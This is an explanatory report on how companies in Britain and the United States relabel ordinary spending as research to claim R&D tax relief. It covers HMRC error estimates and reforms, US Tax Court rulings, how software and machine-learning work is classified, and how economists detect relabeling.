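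The low fraud figure doesn't show how much of the error was deliberate, because a caseworker needs evidence that the claimant set out to misrepresent the facts before classifying a claim as fraud. Claims with fraud indicators made up about 5% of the value claimed, while 26% of the value was wrong. Even if every pound in the suspicious claims was wrong, they would account for only about a fifth of the errors. For the rest, the figures don't distinguish careless claims from deliberate relabeling.

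The 25.8% rate is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on relabeling in the small-firm scheme in 2021–22. Its closeness to China's 24.2% means little, because the two figures cover very different groups of firms.

### How the government tightened the rules

The government first limited the payable relief a small company could receive to £20,000 plus three times its payroll taxes (the income tax and National Insurance it handles for its staff), for accounting periods from April 2021. A company with £30,000 in payroll taxes could receive up to £110,000, and one with no employees up to £20,000. The cap was meant to stop offshore companies with little real activity in Britain from routing work through the country to collect the relief. It does much less against relabeling, because a care home or a software company has plenty of genuine payroll.

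From April 2023 the government cut the relief rate in the small-firm scheme, which reduced the gain from each pound wrongly claimed. It also required companies claiming for the first time, or after a long gap, to notify HMRC within six months of the end of the accounting period. Until then, an agent could go through a company's old accounts and persuade it to claim for years in which nobody there had thought it was doing research.

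Since August 2023, companies have had to submit every claim digitally, with an additional information form that describes their research projects, names any agent involved and identifies the company officer responsible for the claim. A restaurant can no longer submit only a figure, and if its owner signs off a description of recipe development as a scientific project, HMRC can see that the claim is weak before it pays.

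The government then stopped most refunds from being paid directly to advisers. From November 2023 companies could no longer sign over a credit to someone else, and from April 2024 they could no longer, with limited exceptions, nominate an agent to receive the money. Agents can still charge commission, but they now have to collect it from a client who has received the full refund. Also in April 2024, a merged scheme replaced the two old ones for new accounting periods, with extra support for small loss-making companies that spend heavily on research.

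HMRC increased its staff working on research claims from around 100 to more than 500. It checked 9,700 claims in 2023–24, up from 8,300 the year before, and recovered £441 million, up from £288 million. HMRC says it checked 17% of claims, compared with 10% a year earlier. That share rose mostly because claims fell from 90,000 to 61,000, since the number of checks rose by only about a sixth.

Claims from small companies fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The largest reductions in value were in claims on less than £20,000 of spending and in the arts, entertainment and hospitality sectors, where research claims were least plausible.

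### The latest estimates

The next estimates, from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) and the auditor's report published with it, are much lower.

| Year | Wrongly claimed, all schemes | Amount (£ million) | Wrongly claimed, small-firm scheme or its successor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 1,127 | 24.4% | Random audits |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 1,337 | 25.8% | Random audits |
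| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 759 | 14.7% | Random audits |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 493 | 11.1% | Random audits |
| 2024–25 | 5.3% | 442 | 11.0% | Projection |
| 2025–26 | 5.3% | 475 | 11.0% | Projection |

For 2023–24, HMRC randomly sampled 350 claims from small and medium-sized companies, all filed after the additional information form became compulsory. Officers had audited 334 of them when HMRC made its estimate, and 109 (33%) were at least partly wrong. The rate was about half in the earlier programmes, although HMRC deliberately included more high-value claims this time.

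HMRC thinks the true rate for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 11.1%, and the fall in the small-firm rate since 2022–23 is not statistically significant. The fall in the overall rate since 2021–22 is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from the small-firm scheme's share of all relief dropping from about 61% in 2021–22 to 41% in 2023–24. Had that share stayed the same, the overall rate for 2023–24 would have been about 8%.

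HMRC also changed how it estimates errors by large businesses. It had used assumptions from its wider estimate of the corporation tax that large businesses fail to pay, but for 2023–24 experienced caseworkers reviewed the paperwork for 106 randomly chosen claims. The estimated error rate for large businesses rose from 0.8% to 1.3%, so the new method did not cause the overall decline and probably made it look slightly smaller.

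The 5.3% figures are projections that assume error rates stay at their 2023–24 levels, about 11% for small and medium-sized companies and 1.3% for large businesses. The further fall therefore doesn't reflect any measured improvement in small companies' claims. HMRC will probably not have audit results for 2025–26 claims until its 2028–29 accounts. The head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts partly because of these errors, as he has every year since 2019–20. His report describes the 11.1% rate as among the highest in any government spending programme.

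### Whether the checks drove out real research

In *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023), the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, supported HMRC's crackdown but said that HMRC was rejecting valid claims in its bulk enquiries. According to the Institute's members, companies were giving up because fighting an enquiry cost more than the relief was worth, and some were considering not claiming again.

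HMRC replied that it had sometimes fallen short of its service standards and had started work on clearer letters, more consistent penalties and better routes for escalating technical disputes. It also published figures showing that companies and HMRC had settled 89% of completed checks by agreement. Of the 251 formal reviews it concluded in 2023–24, HMRC upheld its original decision in 214, varied it in 33 and cancelled it in fewer than five. HMRC won the one case that reached a tribunal that year.

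These figures address only part of the complaint. A company that drops a valid claim to save on fees appears in the data as a settlement by agreement. HMRC staff also carry out the reviews, though not the same staff who made the decision. About 23% of checks in 2023–24 ended with no adjustment, and the average check lasted 246 days, so many companies with correct claims waited months for a decision.

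Complaints about HMRC's conduct rose from 212 in 2022–23 to 423 in 2023–24 but remained below 5% of checks. HMRC upheld 67 of the 122 complaints it decided in 2022–23 (55%) and 207 of the 475 it decided in 2023–24 (44%). HMRC's commentary says the upheld share rose to around half, but its own table shows a fall. An upheld complaint means that HMRC handled a case badly, not necessarily that it rejected a valid claim.

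*HMRC's view on R&D compliance activity* (2025), from the accountancy firm HaysMac, describes a notable fall in new enquiries by late 2025, though genuine claimants were still struggling with old ones.

Surveys suggest that some firms have cut back on research. Six in ten small and medium-sized firms reported spending less on it since the crackdown, according to Ingham (2026), in *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown*. Attwood (2026), in *R&D tax relief reforms 'discouraging innovation', survey suggests*, describes similar findings. The relief rate fell at almost the same time as the checks increased, so the surveys can't separate the two effects, and firms that have lost money have a reason to blame the reforms. Some of the work they stopped may never have qualified as research.

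*R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the number of claims fell again in 2024–25, by 17%, but the total relief claimed rose by 5% to £8.2 billion. The average claim therefore grew by about a quarter in a year. Small claims had the highest error rate, but in 2021–22 most of the money wrongly claimed was already in claims on more than £100,000 of spending.

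## How US courts and the IRS test research credit claims

An American firm can take a dispute with the IRS over its research credit to the US Tax Court, where a judge examines its projects and publishes the reasons for accepting or rejecting them. These opinions show how ordinary spending gets into a claim and what evidence exposes it. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, as HMRC's random audits can, because the IRS picks the claims it challenges and often settles before trial.

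The credit is in section 41 of the US tax code, and Congress made it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). In court, the firm normally has to prove its claim. The judge presumes that the IRS is right, so a firm that probably did some research can still lose if it can't show how much.

### The four-part test

Judge Greaves (2026), in *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner*, explains the test at length while ruling on a chicken producer's claim. Work qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

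1. The firm is trying to create or improve a "business component", meaning a product, process, computer program, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses.
2. The work relies on engineering or on the physical, biological or computer sciences. Established science is enough.
3. The spending is deductible as a research cost. For this, the firm must lack information it needs to settle the component's capability, method or design, and must investigate in order to get it.
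4. At least 80% of the research activities belong to a process of experimentation. The firm identifies an uncertainty, picks one or more possible solutions and evaluates them by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. The goal must be better function, performance, reliability or quality.

The uncertainty in the third condition must be objective. In a 2019 case, the flour miller Siemer Milling claimed not to know whether a machine could run faster than 3,600 revolutions per minute. It had already run the machine at 5,000, and the Tax Court held that no uncertainty remained.

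The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), which explain how to claim the credit, also list work that never qualifies, including research done abroad, research funded by someone else, and adapting an existing product to one customer's needs. Software a firm writes for its own administration must pass a stricter test. A firm can claim wages, supplies, rent for off-site computers, and usually 65% of what it pays outside researchers.

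### Testing a claim piece by piece

A firm must pass the four-part test separately for each business component. If a component fails as a whole, the judge may apply the "shrinking-back rule" and repeat the test on its most significant part, then on smaller parts, until one passes or none is left.

Suppose a shipyard spends $1 million on research activities for a ferry with a new type of hull. Experiments account for $600,000, or 60%, so the ferry fails the 80% rule. If the hull accounts for $650,000, including all the experiments, then experiments make up 92% of the hull spending, and the shipyard can claim the $650,000. It needs records that separate the hull's costs from those of the rest of the ferry.

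The 80% rule also makes a little relabeling valuable near the threshold. Once experiments reach 80% of a component's research activities, the other 20% counts too, provided it meets the third condition. If experiments made up $790,000 of the ferry's $1 million, the ferry as a whole would fail the test. Relabeling another $10,000 as experimentation would bring the full $1 million into the claim, worth up to $140,000 under the 14% credit.

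Little Sandy Coal Company, the parent of a shipbuilder, lost a $1.1 million credit over this rule, according to Law360's *Little Sandy Coal Company, Inc v. CIR*. The shipbuilder had built 11 vessels of new designs. The company argued that because more than 80% of a vessel was new, at least 80% of the work on it must have been experimentation. But a welder can join the plates of a new hull in a routine way. The Tax Court refused the credit, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the result in 2023. The company had no principled way to determine how much of its activity was experimental, according to Justia's case summary, *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023).

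### Managers' time

A senior manager's salary is tempting to relabel because it is large and it is hard to determine afterwards how much of one person's work was research. Chinese manufacturers had the same opportunity with administrative pay. In the United States, only the pay of people who do the research, supervise it directly or support it directly can count toward the credit. The IRS instructions exclude managers above the first level of supervision, even if they are qualified scientists.

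Scott and Gayla Moore claimed a research credit on the salary and bonus of the president of Nevco, a scoreboard maker that Gayla Moore owned. They said he spent much of his time conducting or supervising research. Nevco did carry out research, but the Tax Court found that the evidence did not establish what fraction of his time he spent on it (Justia, *Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2024). The Seventh Circuit upheld that decision too.

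### A study written after the work

The chicken producer George's of Missouri claimed no research credit on its original returns for 2012 to 2014. In August 2014, after most of the research it would later claim had taken place, it hired the tax consultancy alliantgroup to look for a credit. Its accountants had recommended this, and the owner, Gary George, had never heard of the credit until then. The consultants interviewed employees, collected feed and production records, and matched flocks to a list of research trials. On amended returns filed between 2015 and 2017, the company reported about $63 million of chicken feed as research spending and claimed nearly $4.5 million in credits. The consultants wrote their final reports in 2017 or later.

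The owner had never heard of the credit, so it can't have led him to do more research. Any money the state paid for 2012 and 2013 would therefore have produced no additional research, even where the trials were real.

Greaves had to decide whether the company had run the trials or had relabeled routine data collection as research. He compared the claims with records that employees had made at the time, especially the feed recipes.

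| Trial | What the company said it tested | Evidence | Result | Feed cost of qualifying flocks ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinomycin, 2012 | A higher dose of a drug against gut parasites, with other drugs | Feed recipes show the usual dose | Refused | – |
| HatchPak and Tylan, 2012 | A vaccine and an antibiotic together, against the same parasites | Special recipes, extra examinations of dead birds, comparison with earlier flocks | Allowed | 5.1 |
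| HatchPak and Tylan, 2013 | The same combination again | Staff already expected it to work after the 2012 results | Refused | – |
| Floramax, 2012–13 | Gut bacteria given in drinking water | Only the consultants' study identified the flocks | Refused | – |
| Sporulin and Calsporin, 2013 | Gut bacteria given in feed | Recipes and dates match the flocks | Allowed | 7.3 |
| Phytase, 2012 | Varying doses of a digestive enzyme | Recipes show a constant dose | Refused | – |
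| Vaccine priming, 2014 | A mild vaccine at the hatchery to soften the effects of a stronger one | A dated vaccination plan | Allowed | 1.5 |
| Ross 708, 2014 | A new breed against the usual one | Both breeds raised side by side, university laboratory report | Allowed | 0.4 |

Greaves accepted that the Floramax trials were research but disallowed their costs because he could not check which birds had received the product. He also rejected the claim for the 2013 repeat of the HatchPak trial. The company argued that the birds' poor results that year proved there had been uncertainty, but Greaves held that the uncertainty must exist when the work begins.

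Feed for the flocks in the successful trials cost about $14.3 million, or 23% of the spending claimed. The company also lost the 14% credit rate. A firm that can't prove any research spending in the three baseline years gets a credit of 6% of its current research spending. The consultants had estimated research spending for 2009 to 2011 by assuming it was 10.23% of supply costs, the same share as in the claim years. The judge found no factual basis for this and applied the 6% rate, according to KPMG's summary, *U.S. Tax Court* (2026). At that rate, the credit on $14.3 million is at most about $0.86 million, roughly a fifth of the credit originally claimed.

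Even that smaller claim is mostly ordinary spending, since the company raised its chickens to sell and would have fed them anyway. The IRS argued that the feed was a normal production cost. Greaves disagreed because the company had to raise birds to full weight to learn whether a treatment worked. The birds were therefore "pilot models", like a prototype aircraft, and the whole cost of raising them counted.

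That result depended on how Greaves classified the research. When a firm tests a cheaper way to make the same product, it can claim only what the experiment cost beyond normal production. The IRS said that George's was trying to produce the same chicken for less money. Greaves found that the company wanted a healthier and more uniform chicken, so the chicken was the business component and the cost of all its feed counted toward the credit. Firms therefore have a strong reason to describe a trial as an attempt to improve the product.

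The IRS also sought about $201,000 in penalties for inaccurate returns. The court found that the company had reasonable cause to rely on alliantgroup's advice (Federal Tax Procedure, *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice*, 2026), and reasonable cause is a defence against such penalties. In the model from the first section, a firm that can use this defence has a lower k, because it risks little more than repaying the credit. An adviser paid a share of the refund, like some of the British agents, would have another reason to enlarge the claim.

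The protection is not automatic. Phoenix Design Group, which designs mechanical, electrical, plumbing and fire protection systems for hospitals and laboratories, also hired alliantgroup. The company lost its case in 2024 and had to pay accuracy penalties, according to Weaver's *The IRS Strikes Down Another Research Credit Claim*.

### Routine engineering and work for clients

Phoenix Design claimed credits on 238 projects between 2015 and 2019. The firm and the IRS agreed to try three of them, and the court found no qualified research in any, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court determines no qualified research in judgment sample*. The ruling did not bind the parties on the other 235 projects, but the court expected it to help them settle.

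Design firms have trouble claiming the credit because nearly every job starts with unknowns, such as the size of a duct, that engineers resolve through ordinary measurement and calculation. In *Betz* (2023), the Tax Court held that any uncertainty about the design of an oxidizer, a device that burns off industrial fumes, ended once the firm had the measurements and calculations needed to size it. The court also held that minor changes to suit a particular site were not research.

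Trying out other companies' products is also a weak basis for a claim. Siemer Milling ground samples of new wheat varieties and tested the flour, and the court thought this was closer to shopping among available products than to experimentation. George's also tested purchased products, but it won on some of them because it had a hypothesis, a comparison group or past data, and an analysis of the results.

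A research credit claim can fail because a client funded the work, even when nobody disputes that the work was research. Adrian Smith + Gordon Gill Architecture designed towers meant to be among the tallest in the world, and by the time of trial the IRS had conceded that the firm's work passed the four-part test. In *Adrian D. Smith and Nancy W. Smith, et al. v. Commissioner*, Judge Weiler (2026) still had to decide whether the clients had funded the research. One contract set a fixed price of about $298 million, payable in monthly instalments that depended on progress. KPMG (2026) reads the decision as confirming that professional firms face a high bar in proving that their clients did not fund the research. The rule against claiming funded research matters for relabeling because a design firm could otherwise collect a subsidy for work its clients had already paid for.

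### What a firm must disclose

The IRS now asks for more of this evidence when a firm files its claim. For refund claims sent after June 18, 2024, a firm must identify every business component the claim covers and the research activities for each, and give its total costs for wages, supplies and contract research. Until January 10, 2027, firms have 45 days to fix an incomplete claim (IRS, 2025). Firms that amend a return must also describe the information they were trying to discover, according to KPMG (2025), and an excessive refund claim can bring a 20% penalty.

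A broader requirement for original returns is Section G of Form 6765, which was optional for earlier years but is compulsory for tax years that begin after 2025, so most firms will first complete it in 2027. A firm must list its business components from the most expensive down, until it has covered 80% of its qualifying spending or reached 50 components. For each one, it reports spending on supplies, computer rental and contract research, and separate wage totals for people who did, directly supervised or supported the research.

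Other parts of the form address familiar ways of inflating a claim. Firms must report how much of the claim is officers' pay and whether it includes any new category of expense. An auditor would expect to see a new category if a firm had started to count overhead as research. A firm that adds a category must also adjust its baseline years to match.

A firm can skip Section G on an original return if its qualifying spending is at most $1.5 million and its average receipts are at most $50 million. New businesses that take the credit against payroll tax can also skip it. In Britain the smallest claims had the highest error rates, so the exemption may leave out the claimants who are most often wrong. It leaves out much less of the money, because corporations with receipts above $250 million claim most of the federal credit.

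The IRS also learns less from Section G than HMRC does from its compulsory form. On an original return, an American firm lists each component and its costs but doesn't have to describe the uncertainty or the experiments. An examiner could see that "Project 14" used $3 million of wages but would have to open an audit to learn what the project was.

Accountants nevertheless expect the form to change how firms prepare claims. Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, argues that the usual interviews and spreadsheets were not built for reporting by component. Meadows (2026), in *Section G is Here*, writes that filing a claim was always easy but keeping the credit will now be much harder.

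### Whether the paperwork defeats real research

Engineers keep records to finish a project and rarely note which hours were experimentation. Tax advisers therefore object that strict rules of proof deny the credit to firms that did the research. DLA Piper's *What's Enough?* (2023) predicted that the Little Sandy Coal ruling would encourage the IRS to keep demanding extensive and specific proof. Tax Controversy 360's *Pilot models at scale*, written by tax lawyers, reports that audit teams have increasingly pushed for highly detailed records made at the time of the work.

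Taxpayers pay these advisers, but the cases give them some support. The appeals court recognised that Little Sandy Coal's shipbuilder had done some qualified research, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Life After Little Sandy*, but the company still received no credit. In the George's case, alliantgroup left all staff wages out of the claim because allocating them would have taken more effort than the credit was worth.

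Trials are also slow and expensive. Weiler ruled in June 2026 on designs from 2008 to 2010. Firms can agree with the IRS to go to trial on only a few sample projects, as Phoenix Design did, but that doesn't exempt them from producing documents on the rest. The Tax Adviser's *Tax Court declines to limit discovery for sampled research credit claims* describes how the Tax Court has refused requests to limit the exchange of evidence to the sample.

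Courts have held that the law requires proof but no particular kind of document. Greaves allowed several of the George's trials without any time logs, relying on testimony supported by ordinary business records. When a firm clearly did some research, judges may also estimate an amount, but only if the evidence gives them a basis for it. The Seventh Circuit ruled against Little Sandy Coal but accepted that the wages of employees who supported the research could count towards the 80%, according to Miller Canfield's *Seventh Circuit Decision Complicates Documentation of Research Activities for Tax Credit Purposes* (2023).

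Records made for other purposes are good evidence because nobody wrote them to win a credit. The employee who entered a constant dose of phytase in 2012 had no reason to help or hurt a claim that did not yet exist. Once a firm knows about the credit, it can call a routine job an experiment from the first day, write down a hypothesis and log the hours. The disclosure rules hinder relabeling much more when a firm starts looking for research after the year has ended than when it plans its claim in advance.

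## When software and machine learning engineering counts as research

Software engineers often don't know in advance how a program will perform, so they write a version, test it and change it. In the George's chicken case, a special feed recipe or a comparison flock helped the judge tell a trial from ordinary farming. But a software team produces test logs and version histories whether or not it is doing research.

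Software made up nearly 43% of the research that US businesses performed in 2021, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the Frascati Manual. Businesses reported $634 billion of research spending that year, so misclassifying a tenth of the software work would change the total by more than $25 billion. Amazon has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any line between its research and its other development costs would be "imprecise", and it doesn't report research separately to investors.

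### Three tests for software

The OECD counts a software project as research only if it can't be completed without a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. Software projects rarely fail the Frascati definition's reproducibility requirement, because code is easy to reproduce. They more often fail on novelty, creativity and uncertainty. Customising, imitating or reverse-engineering software that the industry already uses is not novel, and doubt about whether customers will buy a program is not a technical uncertainty. The OECD has since published a final version of this guidance.

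The British test is similar. HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), the text of the government's guidelines, measures the advance and the uncertainty against public knowledge or what a competent professional could readily deduce from it, not against the company's own knowledge. Since April 2023 the guidelines have also treated mathematical advances as science.

HMRC's software guidance, *CIRD81960*, says a company can't simply name artificial intelligence as the area of its advance. The company has to explain what is new compared with what is publicly available. A project that would have qualified a few years ago may fail today because a solution has since become available.

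Under the British guidelines, a company can claim tax relief for working out something that a rival has already done but kept as a trade secret, and several companies can claim for similar work at the cutting edge. If five AI developers each discover the same unpublished training trick, all five may have done research.

The American four-part test depends more on what the firm itself doesn't know. The US Treasury's final rule on software, in the Federal Register (2016), gives two examples involving load balancing, or spreading incoming requests across several servers. The rule counts the work as research when a firm finds that existing algorithms can't cope with its volatile traffic, so it designs several new ones and tests them systematically. It doesn't count picking a standard method without testing any alternative.

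Choosing between vendors' products does not count as research, and neither does setting up a purchased business system by selecting from its templates and copying data into it. But if a firm has to experiment with new algorithms to keep its old and new systems synchronised, it can claim that part of the project under the shrinking-back rule.

| | OECD research statistics | US research credit | UK research relief |
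|---|---|---|---|
| Who must lack the answer | The industry | The firm | A competent professional using public knowledge |
| Work that usually fails | Customising or imitating existing software | Choosing between existing products, adapting one for a single customer | Routine copying, adaptation or optimisation |
| Software for the firm's own administration | Same criteria as other software | Extra innovation test | Same test as other software |

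### The American rule for internal software

The extra American test applies to software a firm develops for its own financial management, human resources or support services. The last group includes marketing, legal services and compliance with government rules. Such software must pass the four-part test and also have a "high threshold of innovation", which has three conditions:

- If the project succeeds, the software would cut costs, increase speed or bring some other measurable improvement that is substantial and economically significant.
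- The firm commits substantial resources, and technical risk makes it substantially uncertain that it will recover them within a reasonable period.
- The firm can't buy or license software that would do the job without modifications that would themselves meet the other two conditions.

This test does not apply to most of an AI developer's software. The rule exempts software that a firm sells, software that customers use online, and free services that earn money from advertising. It also exempts internal software developed for use in qualifying research, such as a program that schedules experiments. A model the developer builds only to screen its own job applicants would have to pass the test.

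Which category applies depends on what the firm intends when development starts. If a firm builds a tool for its own offices and later finds that it could sell the tool, only the improvements it makes for sale are exempt from the extra test. Some commenters on the proposed rule objected that plans change during a project. The Treasury replied that Congress meant the credit to encourage research, not to reward firms for work they would have done without expecting the credit.

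Some software serves both the firm's administration and outsiders. The firm can separate out the part that only outsiders use and apply the ordinary rules to it. It may count 25% of the qualifying research spending on the rest if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of that part's use. This creates a small jump in the credit at the 10% threshold. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on qualifying research for an assistant that answers questions from both its staff and its customers, and can't separate the two functions. If it expects customers to make up 9% of use, it can count none of that spending unless the assistant passes the innovation test. At 10%, it can count $2.5 million, which is worth up to $350,000 under the 14% credit.

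The firm makes this forecast before the software exists, and may measure use by processing time, data transferred, number of screens or another reasonable method. An auditor can later compare the forecast with actual use, but an inaccurate forecast does not prove that the firm was dishonest.

### Three British software cases

Get Onbord, a small British company, tried to use AI to automate the identity and risk checks that financial firms run on new clients. The project relied heavily on open-source software, according to the tax publisher Ross Martin. HMRC said the work did not advance overall knowledge or capability. After the company sent more information, HMRC called the work "impressive" but still refused the claim, as Taxation's *Application satisfied tests for research and development* (2024) reports.

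The company appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax disputes, and won. Its former director, Mr Cahill, argued that HMRC's reasoning would disqualify all software development, because every project uses existing algorithms. The tribunal agreed that, under the guidelines, a project can be research even if some of its components are not new. It accepted Cahill as a competent professional even though he had no formal software qualifications, because he had written code and spent more than 25 years building models for investment banks.

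HMRC's evidence was weak. ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024), from the chartered accountants' professional body, quotes the tribunal's finding that the HMRC officer had no technology expertise and that his evidence was of no real help. He had not handled a software claim before, and he did not know the credentials of the HMRC computer specialists he had consulted.

First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunals, and other companies with software claims lost in the same year. ABGI UK's *A Tale of Two Software R&D Tribunals* (2024) reports that the tribunal agreed with HMRC that a project by Tills Plus was not research. The tribunal also dismissed a publisher's appeal in *Flame Tree Publishing Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), partly because the publisher could not prove that a competent professional had been involved, according to ICAEW.

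### Guidance on machine learning

The OECD draft covers each stage of a machine learning project. Planning can count when it concerns technical questions, such as whether a model could solve the problem, but not when it concerns legal constraints. Data preparation counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project, so a firm should leave out the cost of cleaning data that it also needs for its ordinary business. Practitioners may call designing and training a model "research", but the OECD thinks this work is usually experimental development at best, and it often relies on existing model libraries. Monitoring and maintaining a finished model is the least likely stage to count.

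Australia's government gives a more concrete example, which the OECD summarises. A fictional company sells farmers a sensor system that helps them decide when to irrigate. It wants to add satellite images, but experts can't predict which combination of image data and weather variables will reveal soil moisture. It repeatedly trains a model on different sets of variables and tests its accuracy. The company concludes that these experiments are core research, and that work done solely or mainly to support them qualifies too.

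The Australian company has a stated hypothesis, a question that experts can't answer in advance, and records of what it tried. Without these, repeated training on different variables would look much like routine optimisation, which the British guidelines exclude.

The OECD warns that as tools automate more of model development, the work could become routine and firms might no longer be able to record it as research. By the same logic, an uncertainty would probably fail the British test if any competent professional could resolve it by giving the task to a widely available AI agent.

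AI agents also change which costs a firm can claim in the United States. The research credit covers employees' wages, so when an agent runs an experiment that an engineer used to run, the firm can no longer claim wages for that work. It can claim the agent's cost only if that cost qualifies in some other way, most likely as payment for the use of computers.

### Which computing costs count

The American research credit covers supplies but excludes property that a firm depreciates, meaning that it deducts the cost over several years, according to the text of section 41 in PolicyRisk's *Internal Revenue Code*. A developer that buys its own chips therefore gets no credit for their cost, even if it uses them only for qualifying research.

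The cost of renting computers can count as research spending, but under rules written in 1989. Someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the firm's premises, and the firm must not be its primary user. The rules were designed for the time-sharing of the 1960s and 1970s, when many users connected to one large central machine. *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, by KPMG staff in The Tax Adviser, explains that the Treasury has never updated them for cloud computing and that the IRS's June 2025 audit guide only repeats the statute.

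The primary-user condition is particularly difficult for AI developers. Neither the statute nor the regulations define "primary user." If it means whoever uses the computer more than half the time, a start-up that rents chips by the hour from a shared pool would probably meet the condition, although it may be unable to check who else used them. A large developer that reserves a whole cluster for several years would probably fail, even though the cloud company owns and runs the machines. The KPMG staff want the Treasury to adopt more flexible rules, which would help their firm's clients.

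A firm also can't claim its own computer rental payments to the extent that others pay it to use substantially identical equipment, according to the official copy of section 41 on GovInfo. This could affect a cloud company that rents chips from one supplier and charges its customers to use similar ones.

In the UK, HMRC warns that a software project may be research and still get no relief if the spending is capital for tax purposes. The guidelines count maintaining computers used for research as a qualifying indirect activity.

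The American rules give a developer a reason to do its research on rented chips and serve its customers on chips it owns. Moving $10 million of research computing onto rented chips that meet the three conditions would increase that year's credit by as much as $1.4 million. This isn't relabeling, because the computing is still used for research, but the firm's reported research spending rises even though it does no more research than before.

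### One machine learning team's year

In this example, a company that sells access to a language model spends $20 million in one year on wages for a team of engineers and $100 million on the team's computing, all on rented chips that meet the American conditions. The table divides the team's work for the year into seven activities and gives the likely treatment of each when a firm claims it as a separate project.

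| Activity | Wages ($ million) | Computing ($ million) | US credit | UK relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new training method | 5 | 15 | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Large pretraining run | 3 | 50 | Disputed | Disputed |
| Routine hyperparameter tuning | 2 | 5 | Disputed | Fails |
| Fine-tuning for a client | 3 | 4 | Fails | Fails |
| Writing prompts | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Building evaluations | 3 | 2 | Disputed | Disputed |
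| Keeping the service running | 3 | 24 | Fails | Fails |

Designing a new training method is the clearest case of research. The team doesn't know which design will work, so it proposes several and compares them. In the UK, the team must also show that a competent professional could not have readily deduced the method from published work.

**The large pretraining run**, which trains a model on a large body of text before any specialised training, is the most expensive item and the hardest to classify. If the team is using a method not yet shown to work at this scale, the company can argue that the whole run is a prototype, as George's did with its chickens. If the team is repeating a proven method with more data, the run looks like production. The OECD notes that some organisations build their own models to avoid relying on suppliers, even when an equivalent product is available, and that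 this spending may not meet its novelty requirement.

A training run can also stop counting as research partway through, because under the British guidelines research ends once the uncertainty is resolved. If the only question is whether training will remain stable, and the team has its answer after two weeks of an eight-week run, HMRC could refuse the claim for the other six weeks. The company might reply that nobody could know how capable the model would be until training finished.

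**Routine hyperparameter tuning** means trying different values for settings that engineers choose before training, such as how much the model changes at each step. An American firm can describe this as systematic trial and error, but the IRS can answer that a standard search does not resolve any real uncertainty about the design. The British guidelines exclude optimisation and "fine-tuning" (in the everyday sense) that do not materially affect the underlying technology. The same search can count in either country if the team needs it to test a new training method fairly.

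Fine-tuning a model for a client means training it further on that client's data. The American rules exclude adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, and if the client pays regardless of the result, the work may also be excluded as funded research. HMRC considers customisation unlikely to qualify unless it takes the software substantially beyond its existing capabilities.

**Writing prompts** means choosing the instructions the model receives. The team may try dozens of versions, but it is using the model's existing abilities, much like a firm configuring a purchased business system. Developing a new automated method of writing prompts could be research.

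Whether **building evaluations**, or tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, counts as research depends on what the results are for. HMRC accepts testing that feeds back into resolving a technical uncertainty, and rejects testing that only confirms that a finished product works. Devising a new scientific or technological test method can also qualify as an indirect activity in the UK. The American rules exclude routine testing and quality control. A team would therefore have a good claim for a test that shows why its new training method fails, but not for one that produces scores for a product launch, and many evaluations do both.

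**Keeping the service running** consists mostly of deployment, monitoring and fixing faults, all of which HMRC excludes unless a new technological uncertainty appears. If the team has to invent a load-balancing algorithm because existing ones fail, as in the Treasury's example, it can claim that project separately.

The same engineer may do several of these jobs. Under American law, all of an employee's wages count if substantially all of her work is qualifying research, or directly supervises or supports it. If "substantially all" means 80%, as it does in the rule on experimentation, an engineer paid $500,000 who spends 79% of her time on research adds $395,000 to the claim, and at 80% she adds the full $500,000. Relabeling 20 hours of her 2,000-hour year as research would then increase the company's credit by up to $14,700.

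A cautious American claim for the team would include only the new training method, at $20 million. Including all the disputed work would bring the claim to $85 million and raise the year's credit by up to $9.1 million, mostly because of the pretraining run. Also including the work that doesn't qualify would raise the credit by up to another $4.9 million. If the company owned its chips, it could claim only the wages, so the disputed work would add at most $1.1 million to the credit and the work that doesn't qualify at most $1 million.

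## How economists detect relabeled research spending

Auditors judge claims one at a time, and a good adviser can make almost any claim look plausible. Economists instead look for patterns across many firms. Real research should eventually produce inventions and raise productivity, while relabeling should reduce other recorded spending. Each of these patterns can also have other causes, so a study's reliability depends on how well it rules them out.

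### Whether inventions follow the spending

If firms only relabel ordinary spending, a tax incentive raises reported research but not the number of inventions. A rise in patents is therefore evidence that some of the new research is real. Inventive firms claim more tax relief anyway, so researchers need to compare similar firms that got different amounts of relief.

*Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compares similar UK companies that qualified for different rates of tax relief. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits for its small-firm scheme, raising the limit on total assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies in the scheme could deduct an extra 75% of their research spending, and larger companies an extra 30%. A company with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, so if companies just below the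 limit have more patents, the tax relief is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The researchers used each company's assets in 2007, before the new limit took effect, and found no sign that companies had bunched just below it.

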